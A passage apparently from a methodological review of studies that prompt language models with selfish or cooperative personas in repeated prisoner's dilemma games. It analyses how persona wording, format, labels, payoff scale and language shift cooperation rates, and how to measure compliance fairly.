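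They wrote the same persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. Each version told the model to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive, so it mixed a selfish instruction with a competitive one. Separately, they described the game in standard terms, in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or in terms of risk. They also presented the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The largest differences in self-play cooperation, in percentage points, were:

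| Model | Persona format | Game wording | Form of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

All the persona effects were statistically significant. The effect of game wording was not significant for Gemini, and the effect of the form of the history was significant only for GPT-5.2.

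GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds against itself when the persona was written as prose, about 97% when it was a table and 23.0% when it was a list. In self-play, the list made the model look more selfish but made it worse at achieving the selfish goal, because its average payoff fell by 1.48 points a round, roughly half of what it earned with the prose.

The unconditional cooperator gives a clearer test, because defecting against it always scores 5 points instead of 3. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more against this opponent with the table than with the prose. That is the largest possible gap, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round, including the last, with the prose. With the list, it must have cooperated about 73% of the time. A tester could therefore conclude that GPT-5.2 ignores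 selfish instructions or that it follows them perfectly, depending on whether they used only the prose or only the table.

In the table result, GPT-5.2 defected from the first round against the unconditional cooperator but cooperated almost throughout in self-play, even though it could not have known at the start how either opponent would play. Some other difference between the two set-ups, such as the surrounding prompt text, probably contributed. Unreadable replies counted as defections, so it would also be worth checking how many there were in each format.

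Changing the format therefore changed the conclusions about selfishness for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The conclusions for DeepSeek V3.2 changed less, at least in self-play. Ye and colleagues classify the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably as "implementation-sensitive", meaning that it depends on choices that should be irrelevant. Stability in self-play also does not reliably predict stability against other opponents. Switching GPT-5.2 from prose to the table changed its cooperation by 1.2 points in self-play, but by an average of 58.9 points with the fixed opponents.

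Even the prose persona did not produce a consistent cooperation rate. Moral wording raised GPT-5.2's self-play cooperation by 19.3 percentage points, so the rate with standard wording was at most 80.7%, but the same persona produced a rate of 98.2% in the comparison of formats.

Large differences between models may persist across changes in wording more than the exact rates do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rewrites a public goods game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens with the original wording and 94.0% with the new one. o1-mini contributed moderately more with the new wording but still leaned strongly towards defection. However, the new wording had only one run.

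### Portraits in Split or Steal

The study by Leon and colleagues shows how much portraits can change play. Four open models (Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B) each played 20 characters in a game with the 5-3-1-0 payoffs, in which "split" means cooperate and "steal" means defect. Their partner was GPT-4.1 mini, which had no character or fixed rule. The players talked in European Portuguese before each choice. Each model played every character at two temperature settings, for a total of 160 games of 15 rounds.

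Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Ministral and Phi-4 split in every round of most games, whatever the portrait. In those games, their cooperation rate was 1 and their switch rate (the share of rounds after the first in which a player changed its move) was 0. The two Gemma models varied more, sometimes playing like tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift.

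The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the characters by personality:

| Group | Characters | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 5 | Among the most consistently cooperative |
| Principled | 3 | Among the most consistently cooperative |
| Reactive | 5 | Mostly cooperative, with some exploitation |
| Self-interested | 5 | Mostly cooperative, with more stealing and exploitation |
| Analytical | 2 | Least mutual splitting and a strong tendency to exploit |

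The characters written to be self-interested were therefore not clearly the most selfish players. But the analytical group contained only a detached philosophy student and a risk-loving economics student, so one unusual character could account for much of its result. The groups also mixed characters who differ in ways that matter for residual cooperation. For example, the principled group included a nurse, a teacher and Marta, an athlete who always wants to finish ahead.

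High cooperation here is weak evidence that the model disobeyed. The prompt listed the payoffs but did not set earning points as a goal, and it told the model to decide "based on who you are, not what seems fair". Every game used a portrait, so there is no portrait-free baseline for calculating a compliance share. Ministral also often revealed its choice at the end of its message, so its partner could respond to it.

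### What to fix and report

A tester should write several paraphrases of each instruction and report the cooperation rate for each one. Huynh and colleagues reworded their standard prompt twice. Four models changed their contributions by no more than about one unit, but Grok's average fell from 35.1 to 31.8 with one version and 20.6 with the other. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tests a line that preselects a choice for the model. Models followed that choice less when the line was worded as permission and more when it was worded as an instruction, and the difference was large enough to move the same model from low to high compliance.

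The tester should also report where the instruction appears. Many models accept a system message, which gives general instructions for the conversation, and a user message, which contains the immediate request. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* puts the trait in the system message and the game in the user message, while Leon and colleagues put both the portrait and the rules in the system message. If a model follows instructions in one message more closely than in the other, putting the selfish and cooperative instructions in different messages would bias the comparison.

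With neutral action labels, such as the letters F and J or the colours blue and yellow, the model has to work out from the payoffs which action is selfish, so testers need to check that it can. Neutral labels can still bias the results if each one stands for the same action throughout a study. Option A means defect in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* but cooperate in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), so a model that always chose A would look completely selfish in the first and completely cooperative in the second.

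The remedy is to counterbalance by swapping the meanings of the labels in half the games and, independently, swapping the order of the options. Five paraphrases, two placements, two label assignments and two orders make 40 versions of each instruction. Running 30 games of each version would take 1,200 games per model and opponent, but a tester who can run fewer games can draw a version at random for each game and record which one it was.

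## GPT-3.5 told to be selfish against fixed opponents

*Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* (Phelps and Russell, 2023) appears to be the first systematic test of whether a language model plays selfishly when told to. The 2025 journal version repeated the test on a much larger scale. Both used GPT-3.5, so the results come from models that are now several generations old. The design is still instructive because it has a control group, several wordings of each role, and scripted opponents against which the best selfish play is easy to calculate.

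### Roles, partners and prompt

For the journal version, Phelps and Russell wrote three one-sentence roles for each of five groups. The table gives one role from each group and the group's cooperation rate across all its games.

| Group | One of its roles | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | A selfless philanthropist dedicated to improving other people's lives | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Cooperative | A diplomatic negotiator who looks for mutually beneficial solutions | 0.62 | 0.67 |
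| Control | A participant in a psychology experiment | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Selfish | A shrewd businessperson who exploits chances for personal profit | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Competitive | An athlete driven to win at any cost | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The other two control prompts were "You are a helpful assistant" and no role. None of the roles mentions payoffs, because Phelps and Russell wanted to reuse them in other games. The selfish and competitive groups overlap. One competitive role is a ruthless trader who puts personal gain first, and one selfish role is a politician who seeks power by any means. Comparing the two groups therefore only loosely tests the difference between wanting a high score and wanting to outscore the opponent.

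Each role was paired with 30 randomly drawn presentations. These varied the capitalisation, the partner's pronoun, the names of the two actions, which name meant "cooperate", which action came first, and whether the model had to explain its choices. Each pairing of a role with a presentation counts as one participant, for a total of 450. The four scripted partners were an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, and two tit-for-tat players, one opening with cooperation and one with defection. Each participant played three games against each partner at each of two temperatures (0.1 and 0.6) on each of three versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in March, June and November 2023. That comes to 72 games per participant and 32,400 in all.

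The prompt stated that the model would choose "for a total of 6 rounds", so a selfish player knew enough to defect in the last one. The messages between rounds reported the partner's move and both players' earnings but not the round number, so the model had to keep count. It could do so at least sometimes. In a sample game from the 2023 preprint, the model played a competitive entrepreneur, defected six times and correctly called the sixth choice the final round. The prompt described the partner as another person waiting in the next room and did not reveal the partner's rule.

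The prompt told every group, including the altruists, that the object was "to earn as much money as possible" and that they should act in keeping with their role. Phelps and Russell kept this text constant so that differences between groups would come from the roles alone. But the stated object agrees with the selfish roles and conflicts with the altruistic and cooperative ones, and it makes the control group less than neutral. Presenting the two actions as investment projects may also have had some influence. After a reviewer questioned this framing, a small extra study that replaced "investment" with "donation" or used neither word found modest effects.

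### What the averages hide

The means follow the order the roles suggest, but the selfish and competitive groups still cooperated in more than a third of rounds. The same roles produced almost complete selfishness in a one-shot dictator game, where the model decides how much money to give a partner who has no say. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1, the selfish group scored 0.05 and the competitive group 0.03.

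The selfish games had a mean cooperation rate of 0.41, but the middle half of them spanned a range of 0.83, or five rounds out of six. At least a quarter of the games must therefore have had five or six cooperative moves, and at least another quarter had one or none, so the mean does not describe a typical game.

Much of this spread came from differences between participants in the same group. Phelps and Russell fitted a statistical model in which each participant has its own tendency to cooperate, after allowing for group, partner and version. A participant one standard deviation above the average had about 2.7 times the usual odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting). In the June version, giving GPT-3.5 a selfish role instead of a control prompt lowered the odds by a factor of 2.0 to 3.6, depending on the partner. The presentation and the exact choice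 of role within a group therefore mattered about as much as whether the role was selfish.

One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 sometimes chose by label or position. The design randomized the order of the options, so a model that always took the first one would cooperate throughout for about half the participants and never for the rest. Its mean cooperation would be about 0.5 in every group, and even an occasional habit of this kind would pull the group means towards that value. Some of the selfish group's cooperation may therefore come from ignoring the payoffs. Phelps and Russell treated the presentation as background variation and concentrated on the roles, but their published data would let anyone check this by comparing participants with different labels and orders.

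### Selfish players and their partners

The paper reports how each partner affected cooperation as odds ratios. Converted into cooperation rates for a typical selfish participant, they give roughly the following:

| Partner | March version | June version | November version | Best selfish response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Always defects | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0 |
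| Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

(They average slightly less than 0.41 because a typical participant was less cooperative than the mean of a widely spread group.)

The March and June versions cooperated more with the unconditional cooperator than with the unconditional defector, whereas a selfish player has most to gain from testing a friendly partner and then exploiting it. The November version responded less to its partner. Phelps and Russell report no significant effect for it, but they set a strict threshold of p < 0.0001 because they had so many games. The differences in how it played against partners that opened with cooperation and those that opened with defection had p-values between 0.001 and 0.003, so it probably had a weaker form of the same tendency.

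The overall mean of 0.41 is almost equal to the best-response average of 0.417 only because two errors cancelled out. GPT-3.5 cooperated too much with the two partners whose moves didn't depend on its own, and too little with the two that would have rewarded cooperation.

This is clearer from the earnings. Against the two unconditional partners, a player's total depends only on how often it cooperates. Always defecting earns $60 in total, while choosing at random earns $45 on average. At the cooperation rates in the table, GPT-3.5 would earn about $48 with the March version, $52 with June and $49 with November. So even in the two match-ups where the best play is simplest, the selfish roles took GPT-3.5 less than halfway from random choice to the best play.

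The partner's opening move seems to have mattered more than the rule it followed afterward. In all 15 comparisons (five groups in each of three versions), GPT-3.5 cooperated at similar rates with the unconditional defector and the tit-for-tat player that opens with defection, with no significant differences. It apparently did not adjust to the fact that one of these partners would return its cooperation. It also treated the unconditional cooperator and the tit-for-tat player that opens with cooperation similarly in 13 of 15 comparisons. In the other two, the selfish and competitive groups in the June version cooperated more with tit-for-tat. The selfish group's cooperation rate was 0.46 with tit-for-tat and 0.35 with the unconditional cooperator. A selfish player should differ in this direction, and this is the strongest evidence in these results that a selfish role led the model to distinguish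 a partner who retaliates from one who does not.

The benchmark for the competitive group is zero cooperation with all four partners, but its mean was 0.34. In theory, a selfish player should cooperate more than a competitive one, and the selfish group did so in all three versions. But it also cooperated more than the competitive group with the unconditional cooperator, which both groups should have exploited, so the difference is poor evidence of strategic thinking.

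### What Phelps and Russell expected

The results supported three of the ten hypotheses. The cooperative group cooperated more than the selfish and competitive groups, and it cooperated more with partners that opened with cooperation than with the tit-for-tat player that opened with defection. Cooperation was also higher in the repeated game than in the one-shot game.

Three predictions failed: that the versions would behave alike, that the cooperative group would favour the less friendly tit-for-tat player over the unconditional defector, and that the selfish group would keep cooperation to a minimum whatever the partner did.

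The failed hypothesis about selfish play was a doubtful standard. Phelps and Russell introduce it by suggesting that selfish players would sometimes cooperate to win a partner's trust and then defect to exploit it, which is close to the best response to tit-for-tat. But the formal hypothesis was that selfish players would cooperate minimally with everyone, which would cost them $10 against the friendlier tit-for-tat player. So the rejection of the hypothesis does not by itself count against GPT-3.5, though the model's high cooperation rates with the two unconditional partners do.

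The other four hypotheses had partial support:

- The control group differed from the selfish and competitive groups but played much like the cooperative one.
- The altruists cooperated most in the repeated game, but not significantly more than the cooperative group in the one-shot game.
- They cooperated at a high rate with every partner (at least 0.75) only in the November version.
- The competitive group cooperated little whatever the partner in two of the three versions, but it came out below the selfish group, not above it as predicted.

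### An earlier run with the opposite pattern

The results in the 2023 preprint look quite different. It covers 1,800 games at a temperature of 0.2, with a single presentation in which "project green" always meant cooperate and "project blue" always meant defect. A mixed-motive group, with a mean of 0.52, took the place of the cooperative one. As *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* reports, the remaining groups cooperated at these rates:

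| Partner | Altruistic | Control | Selfish | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always defects | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| All partners | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

All three selfish roles exploited the unconditional cooperator almost perfectly. The businessperson cooperated with it in 1% of rounds, and the strategist and the politician never did. All three also defected against the friendlier tit-for-tat player, and so earned about $22 when they could have earned $32.

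The selfish players' cooperation with hostile partners is harder to explain. They must nearly always have defected in round one, since they chose that move before seeing anything and almost never cooperated with a friendly partner. After seeing a defection, they cooperated nearly twice per game on average, at practically the same rate with tit-for-tat as with the unconditional defector. Cooperating once could be a sensible test of whether the partner would cooperate in return, but a player who was testing would then have cooperated much more with tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation.

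Phelps and Russell called the pattern unexpected and took it as a sign that GPT-3.5 could follow the general tone of a role without turning it into a strategy that responds to the partner. The exception was the control prompt about a psychology experiment, with which the model cooperated in 93% of rounds with the unconditional cooperator and 32% with the unconditional defector. This is closer to how people play.

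The journal version kept the same selfish roles and payoffs but changed the presentation, model versions and temperatures, and added earnings to the messages between rounds. GPT-3.5 almost always defected against the unconditional cooperator in the preprint but cooperated at rates of 0.35 to 0.54 in the journal version, and it is impossible to say which change caused the difference. A tester who had only the preprint could conclude that GPT-3.5 was thoroughly selfish when told to be, at least towards cooperative partners. The journal version is a better guide to the model's general behaviour because its result does not depend on one choice of labels and layout.

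### Did GPT-3.5 follow selfish roles less faithfully?

Taking the control group's 0.56 as the default, the journal version's means give the following results for the three measures of asymmetry:

| Group | Change from the default | Compliance share | Distance left to the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Competitive | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Cooperative | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
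| Altruistic | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Measured by the compliance share, GPT-3.5 followed selfish wording at least as faithfully as cooperative wording. The selfish roles moved it 27% of the way to constant defection, while the cooperative roles moved it 14% of the way to constant cooperation. Comparing only the stronger role on each side gives the same order, with 39% for the competitive role and 25% for the altruistic role.

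The results lean slightly the other way when measured by distance from the extreme. The cooperative group finished 0.38 below the ceiling and the selfish group 0.41 above the floor, while the altruistic and competitive groups' distances differed by only 0.01. The cooperative side has a small advantage on this measure because the default was already closer to the ceiling than to the floor. Distance measures how close the final behaviour came to the extreme, but not how much of that behaviour the role produced.

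The difference in shares is also uncertain. Each group had only 90 participants, and they varied widely. By a rough calculation from that variation, the standard error of the gap between the selfish and cooperative shares is about 0.1, so chance could easily account for the gap of 0.13. The gap of 0.26 between the competitive and cooperative shares is less likely to be due to chance. In the preprint the order was the other way round by a small margin, with shares of 0.72 for selfish, 0.74 for competitive and 0.79 for altruistic.

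Averaging over partners is also a problem because constant defection is the best selfish play only against the two unconditional partners. For the March and June versions, the published coefficients are complete enough to calculate shares for those two partners alone. The altruistic group is the fairest comparison, since Phelps and Russell expected altruists to cooperate with everyone.

| Version and partner | Control | Selfish | Altruistic | Selfish share | Altruistic share |
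|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, always cooperates | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| March, always defects | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| June, always cooperates | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| June, always defects | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The negative value means the altruists cooperated slightly less than the control group, but the difference is within the noise. The selfish share is larger in three rows and about equal in the fourth, so there is still no sign of special resistance to selfish roles when the partners are chosen more fairly. But compliance was partial even where obeying was easy. In the June version, the selfish role removed just under half of the cooperation with a partner that never retaliated.

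### What a cooperative player should do

Constant cooperation is a poor target for the cooperative group, because a cooperative person need not keep giving to someone who never gives anything back. Phelps and Russell expected this group to play roughly like tit-for-tat. Over six rounds, a tit-for-tat player cooperates six times with each partner that opens with cooperation, once with the unconditional defector and three times with the less friendly tit-for-tat player, for an average cooperation rate of 0.67. If the target is 0.67, the cooperative group covered 56% of the distance from the default, compared with 14% if the target is 1.

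The wording of the roles is compatible with either target. One cooperative role seeks "the best outcome for all parties involved". Cooperating with a defector raises the pair's combined earnings from $6 to $7 a round, so a player who cared only about the total would keep cooperating. But the partner gets all $7, so the result is not the mutual benefit that the negotiator is supposed to look for.

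In practice, the cooperative roles produced something closer to reciprocity. In the June version, the control group's odds of cooperating were 3.7 times as high with the friendlier tit-for-tat player as with the unconditional defector, and the cooperative group's were 6.8 times as high. The two groups did not differ significantly when playing the unconditional defector. Phelps and Russell suggest that reciprocity may be GPT-3.5's default in social dilemmas, which would explain why a cooperative role changed its behavior so little.

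A fair comparison would also need a new target for the selfish group. If the target is the best-response average of 0.417, the group's share is 105%, slightly more than full compliance. Its play against each partner shows how wrong that figure is. The cooperative group's 56% is unreliable for the same reason, since it also compares one average with another. A reliable figure would need a separate target for each partner and a round-by-round record of moves.

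### Refusals and invalid answers

Phelps and Russell excluded 3,254 of the 32,400 games, or about 10%, because GPT-3.5 refused to play or gave an invalid choice. The excluded share was 14.8% in the control group, 13.9% in the competitive group, 9.9% in the selfish group, 7.2% in the altruistic group and 4.4% in the cooperative group.

Refusals to act ruthlessly may account for some of the missing competitive games, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the control group had the most missing games. In the preprint, all 15 missing games came from the control prompt about a psychology experiment.

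Leaving these games out matters for the asymmetry, because the control group supplies the default for every share. Suppose an experimenter had scored every missing game as six defections, or as six cooperative moves:

| Missing games | Selfish | Competitive | Cooperative | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Scored as defection | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
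| Scored as cooperation | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The selfish and cooperative roles come out equal if the missing games, one in ten, are counted as defections. If those games are counted as cooperation, the cooperative roles barely changed the model's behavior. The cooperative share does not exceed the selfish share under either rule, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which rule the experimenter uses.

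### What one retired model family can establish

OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a later release than the three in the study. To learn more about these games, researchers will have to work from the published data.

The study shows that a model can respond to a selfish role without playing well for itself. In the journal version, the selfish roles lowered cooperation with every partner in the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, yet the model still gave money away to an unconditional defector. This cooperation could come from kindness, but it could equally come from a weak grasp of the game or a habit of choosing by label. A newer model might stop cooperating in this way just by becoming more competent.

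The three versions give little guidance about whether later models told to be selfish would cooperate more or less. Phelps and Russell attribute the differences between versions mainly to the amount of preference training, and they think this training improved the model's grasp of altruism, because the November version's altruists were the most consistent. Selfish play shows no such trend, as cooperation with the unconditional cooperator fell from 0.54 in the March version to 0.35 in June, then rose to 0.43 in November. All three versions also came from one company within a single year, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

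Other model families at the time had different defaults. Llama 3 already cooperated so little with most of the opponents in Fontana and colleagues' experiments that a selfish instruction could have reduced its cooperation far less than GPT-3.5's. A low cooperation rate from Llama 3 under that instruction would therefore be weaker evidence of obedience than the same rate from GPT-3.5.

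## Selfish and cooperative agents paired with each other

GPT-3.5's scripted partners had no instructions of their own. In self-play, both players are copies of one model and each has its own persona, so a selfish player may face another selfish player or a cooperative one. In the largest experiment so far with FAIRGAME, software that runs such games, some models showed clear reversals, which are easy to mistake for cooperation that persists despite selfish instructions.

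### The FAIRGAME design

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, introduced the software with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma about prison sentences. The numbers are penalties, so lower is better:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Choose B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Choosing A lowers a player's own penalty whatever the other does, so A is defection. If both players choose B, each gets a penalty of 2 instead of 6, so B is cooperation. The prompt never uses either word for the options.

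Each player gets a one-line persona, such as "You are selfish." The software runs games between two selfish players, two cooperative players, and one of each. The team used English, French, Arabic, Mandarin Chinese and Vietnamese, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and a GPT-4 model (the paper lists it as GPT-4 in one place and GPT-4o in others). They also tested a harsh version of the game, which raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8 and for mutual cooperation to 5, and a mild version, which raised only the penalty for mutual defection, to 8. The team told the players the number of rounds in some games but not in others. The models made 72,000 decisions in total.

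### Results from 2025

Pairs of selfish agents mostly defected, and their penalties varied little. In mixed pairs, the selfish agent exploited the cooperative one, which ended with the higher penalty. Knowing the number of rounds lowered the penalties of cooperative and mixed pairs but made no difference to selfish pairs. Backward induction predicts more defection when players know the number of rounds, so the cooperative agents probably did not use it.

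Buscemi and colleagues report penalties and not cooperation rates for each persona, and a pair's total penalty does not determine how often it cooperated. With the penalties in the table, a pair's total over ten rounds is

total = 120 − 8 × (rounds in which both cooperated) − 2 × (rounds in which only one did)

A total of 96 could mean that both players cooperated in three rounds and neither did in the other seven, a cooperation rate of 0.3. It could also mean that both cooperated in one round, only one did in eight rounds, and neither did in the remaining round, a rate of 0.5.

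Mixed pairs are more informative. The two players' penalties differ only in rounds where one cooperates alone, and then by 10. If the cooperative agent ends on 72 and the selfish one on 42, the cooperative agent must have cooperated in three more rounds than the selfish one. The same calculation works for the harsh and mild versions, because a lone cooperator gets 10 and a lone defector gets 0 in all three versions. The cooperative agents' higher penalties therefore show that the persona effect in mixed pairs was generally positive.

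The paper is inconsistent about whether the players knew each other's persona. According to its description of the set-up, they never learned it, but its results mention a condition in which they did. If they did, some of the defection may have been a response to the partner's persona.

The team also had models play as well-known characters. A model playing as Adolf Hitler consistently betrayed its partner, and one playing as Mahatma Gandhi consistently cooperated. A persona can therefore push a model's play to either extreme, at least when the model already associates the character with that behaviour.

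### Ten payoff scales

In *More at Stake*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. This scaling doesn't change which choice is better, so a player who cares only about the penalties should play the same way at every scale. However, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played differently when the scale changed. Selfish and mixed pairs tended to defect more in English and French, but there was an early hint of a reversal in Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese, where Mistral's cooperative pairs defected most.

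The same team's larger study, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used newer models and ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000. Each model played 2,000 games, ten for each combination of scale, language and pairing. There were five languages and four pairings, counting the two orders of a mixed pair separately. The five models in the main analysis made 200,000 decisions. A sixth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, appears only in the appendix because Google had marked it as a preview and might change it.

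The persona effect depended on whether any printed penalty exceeded 1. None did at scales 0.01 and 0.1, where the largest penalties were 0.1 and 1. The table gives one average for those two scales and another for the eight larger ones. Half the agents had each persona, so the overall cooperation rate is midway between the selfish and cooperative agents' rates, and both can be calculated from the overall rates and persona effects that the study reports. For Qwen, the results match the paper's averages over all ten scales, which are 0.798 for selfish agents and 0.072 for cooperative ones.

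| Model | Effect, scales up to 0.1 | Selfish | Cooperative | Effect, larger scales | Selfish | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.222 | 0.50 | 0.28 | +0.207 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −0.135 | 0.56 | 0.42 | +0.018 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −0.457 | 0.97 | 0.51 | +0.224 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.441 | 0.58 | 0.14 | −0.303 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
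| Qwen3 235B | −0.912 | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.679 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.577 | 0.36 | 0.93 | +0.680 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

The personas shifted Claude and Gemini 3.5 in the expected direction at the larger scales but in the opposite direction at the two smallest. For Gemini 3.5, the effect jumped from −0.578 at scale 0.1 to +0.122 at scale 0.25. GPT-5.4 Nano's persona made almost no difference at the larger scales. Qwen and Grok shifted in the opposite direction at all ten scales, while Gemini 3.1 never did.

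Every agent had a persona, so the study has no default rate from which to calculate compliance shares. For the three models that followed their personas at larger scales, the distance left to each extreme can still be measured. Claude's selfish agents ended 0.32 from constant defection, and its cooperative agents ended 0.48 from constant cooperation. In both Gemini models, the cooperative agents ended closer to their extreme than the selfish agents did (0.13 against 0.64 for Gemini 3.5, and 0.05 against 0.27 for Gemini 3.1). This was despite the English, French and Vietnamese prompts telling every player to minimise its own penalty, which works against a cooperative persona. Some of the selfish agents' remaining cooperation may also have been in their own interest.

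### Whether a reversal is residual cooperation

Qwen's selfish agents chose B in about 80% of rounds, which by a simple count would be more residual cooperation than almost any other model showed. If this came from a cooperative default that survived the selfish instruction, the default should also have shown up under the cooperative instruction. A model that only partly follows its instructions would cooperate at a rate between zero and its default when told to be selfish, and between its default and 100% when told to be cooperative. Its persona effect could therefore shrink to zero but not turn negative.

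Self-interest does not explain Qwen's play either. Half of its selfish agents played against other selfish agents and half against cooperative ones. Even if the selfish agents always chose B against each other, they must have chosen it in at least 60% of rounds against cooperative partners to reach their overall rate of 0.798. By a similar calculation, the cooperative agents chose B in at most 14% of rounds in these mixed pairs. So in at least 45% of those rounds, the selfish agent took the penalty of 10 while its partner took none. A selfish player would have chosen A to reduce its penalty from 10 to 6, and a reciprocal player would have stopped cooperating with a partner that cooperated so rarely.

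A scoring error is also unlikely. Huynh and colleagues checked the meaning of the two options against the prompt and the recorded penalties, and the same script produced a large positive effect for Gemini 3.1. After three unreadable replies, the script records option A, which can lower measured cooperation but not raise it. The team notes that these checks do not test whether the models understood the game.

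A model that follows its persona can also show an effect near zero if it gets the game the wrong way round in about half its matches. Suppose its effect is 0.7 when it understands the game and −0.7 when it has the game reversed. If half its matches are reversed, the average is zero, and the model appears to ignore its persona, much as GPT-5.4 Nano does. If 35% are reversed, the average is 0.21, close to Claude's. The published averages cannot rule out such a mixture.

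### What could turn the persona around

Game theorists count silence as cooperation with the partner because both prisoners do better if both stay silent than if both confess, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. But a "cooperative" suspect could also mean one who helps the police. Huynh and colleagues consider this ambiguity the most likely explanation for Qwen's and Grok's behavior, though they make no claim about the cause.

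This explains why a cooperative agent might choose A. It explains less well why a selfish agent would choose B, because A gives the lower penalty that the agent is told to seek in the English, French and Vietnamese prompts. To choose B, the model would have to interpret "selfish" as the opposite of helping the police, and stay silent even though that increases its own penalty.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen and Grok may have treated the penalties as rewards. This is an inference from the matrix, and the team does not propose it for either model. Under this reading, option B earns 10 instead of 6 if the other player chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player chooses B. If both players choose A, they earn 6 each, compared with 2 each if both choose B. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but B is now defection and A is cooperation. A model that made this mistake and otherwise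 followed its persona perfectly would get a persona effect of −1.

| Explanation | Selfish agent's choice | Cooperative agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading, full compliance | A | B |
| Correct reading, leftover kindness | Sometimes B | B |
| "Cooperative" means helping the police | A, unless "selfish" means refusing to help them | A |
| Penalties taken as rewards | B | A |

Only the explanation in the last row predicts both halves of Qwen's behaviour without a further assumption. Qwen's effect at scale 0.1 was −0.922, so it may have followed its personas more closely than any other model in the study while misreading the game. The history of play would not correct the mistake, because a model aiming for large numbers would treat each 10 as a success.

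People can make the same mistake with this matrix. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier paper by largely the same team, ranks the payoffs as though 10 were the best, which would make option A cooperation, yet it calls A defection. The paper also reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties by mistake in Vietnamese at scale 0.1. The team inferred this from how the model played and did not ask it which numbers it preferred. In the paper's three-player game, where the payoffs were gains, selfish agents almost never contributed, but the models were older and the game had no prison story.

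### What the five languages show

If describing penalties as rewards affects play, the effect should be strongest in Arabic and Chinese, the only two languages whose prompts tell the player to maximise a reward. *More at Stake* states that native speakers checked that every prompt described lower penalties as better. The larger study reports the faulty goal sentences but keeps them so that its prompts match the published ones.

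The study does not report persona effects by language, but its cooperation rates limit how large they can be. If agents cooperate in 40% of rounds in a given language, the two personas' cooperation rates can differ by at most 80 percentage points, with one persona cooperating in 80% of rounds and the other in none. In general, the largest possible difference is twice the cooperation rate or twice the defection rate, whichever is smaller.

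For Qwen at scale 0.1, the limits for the five languages add up to 4.64, and the average effect of −0.922 requires differences that add up to 4.61. The reversal must therefore have been nearly as large as possible in every language, and at least 0.7 in each after allowing for rounding. Qwen reversed even in English, where the prompt correctly asks for low penalties, so the faulty goal sentence cannot be the whole cause. By the same calculation, Gemini 3.5 reversed in every language at scale 0.1, by more than 0.45 in English.

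The faulty sentence also does not reverse the persona effect in every model. At scale 1, Gemini 3.1's effect must have been at least +0.3 in Arabic and +0.6 in Chinese.

The sentence may have affected Grok. At scale 10, Grok chose B in nearly every round in English, French and Vietnamese, whatever its persona. All of its reversal at that scale came from Arabic and Chinese, where the persona effect averaged about −0.5. But at scale 100, the effect must also have averaged −0.3 or lower across the other three languages. Anyone could use the released transcripts to calculate persona effects by language, which would show how much the sentence matters.

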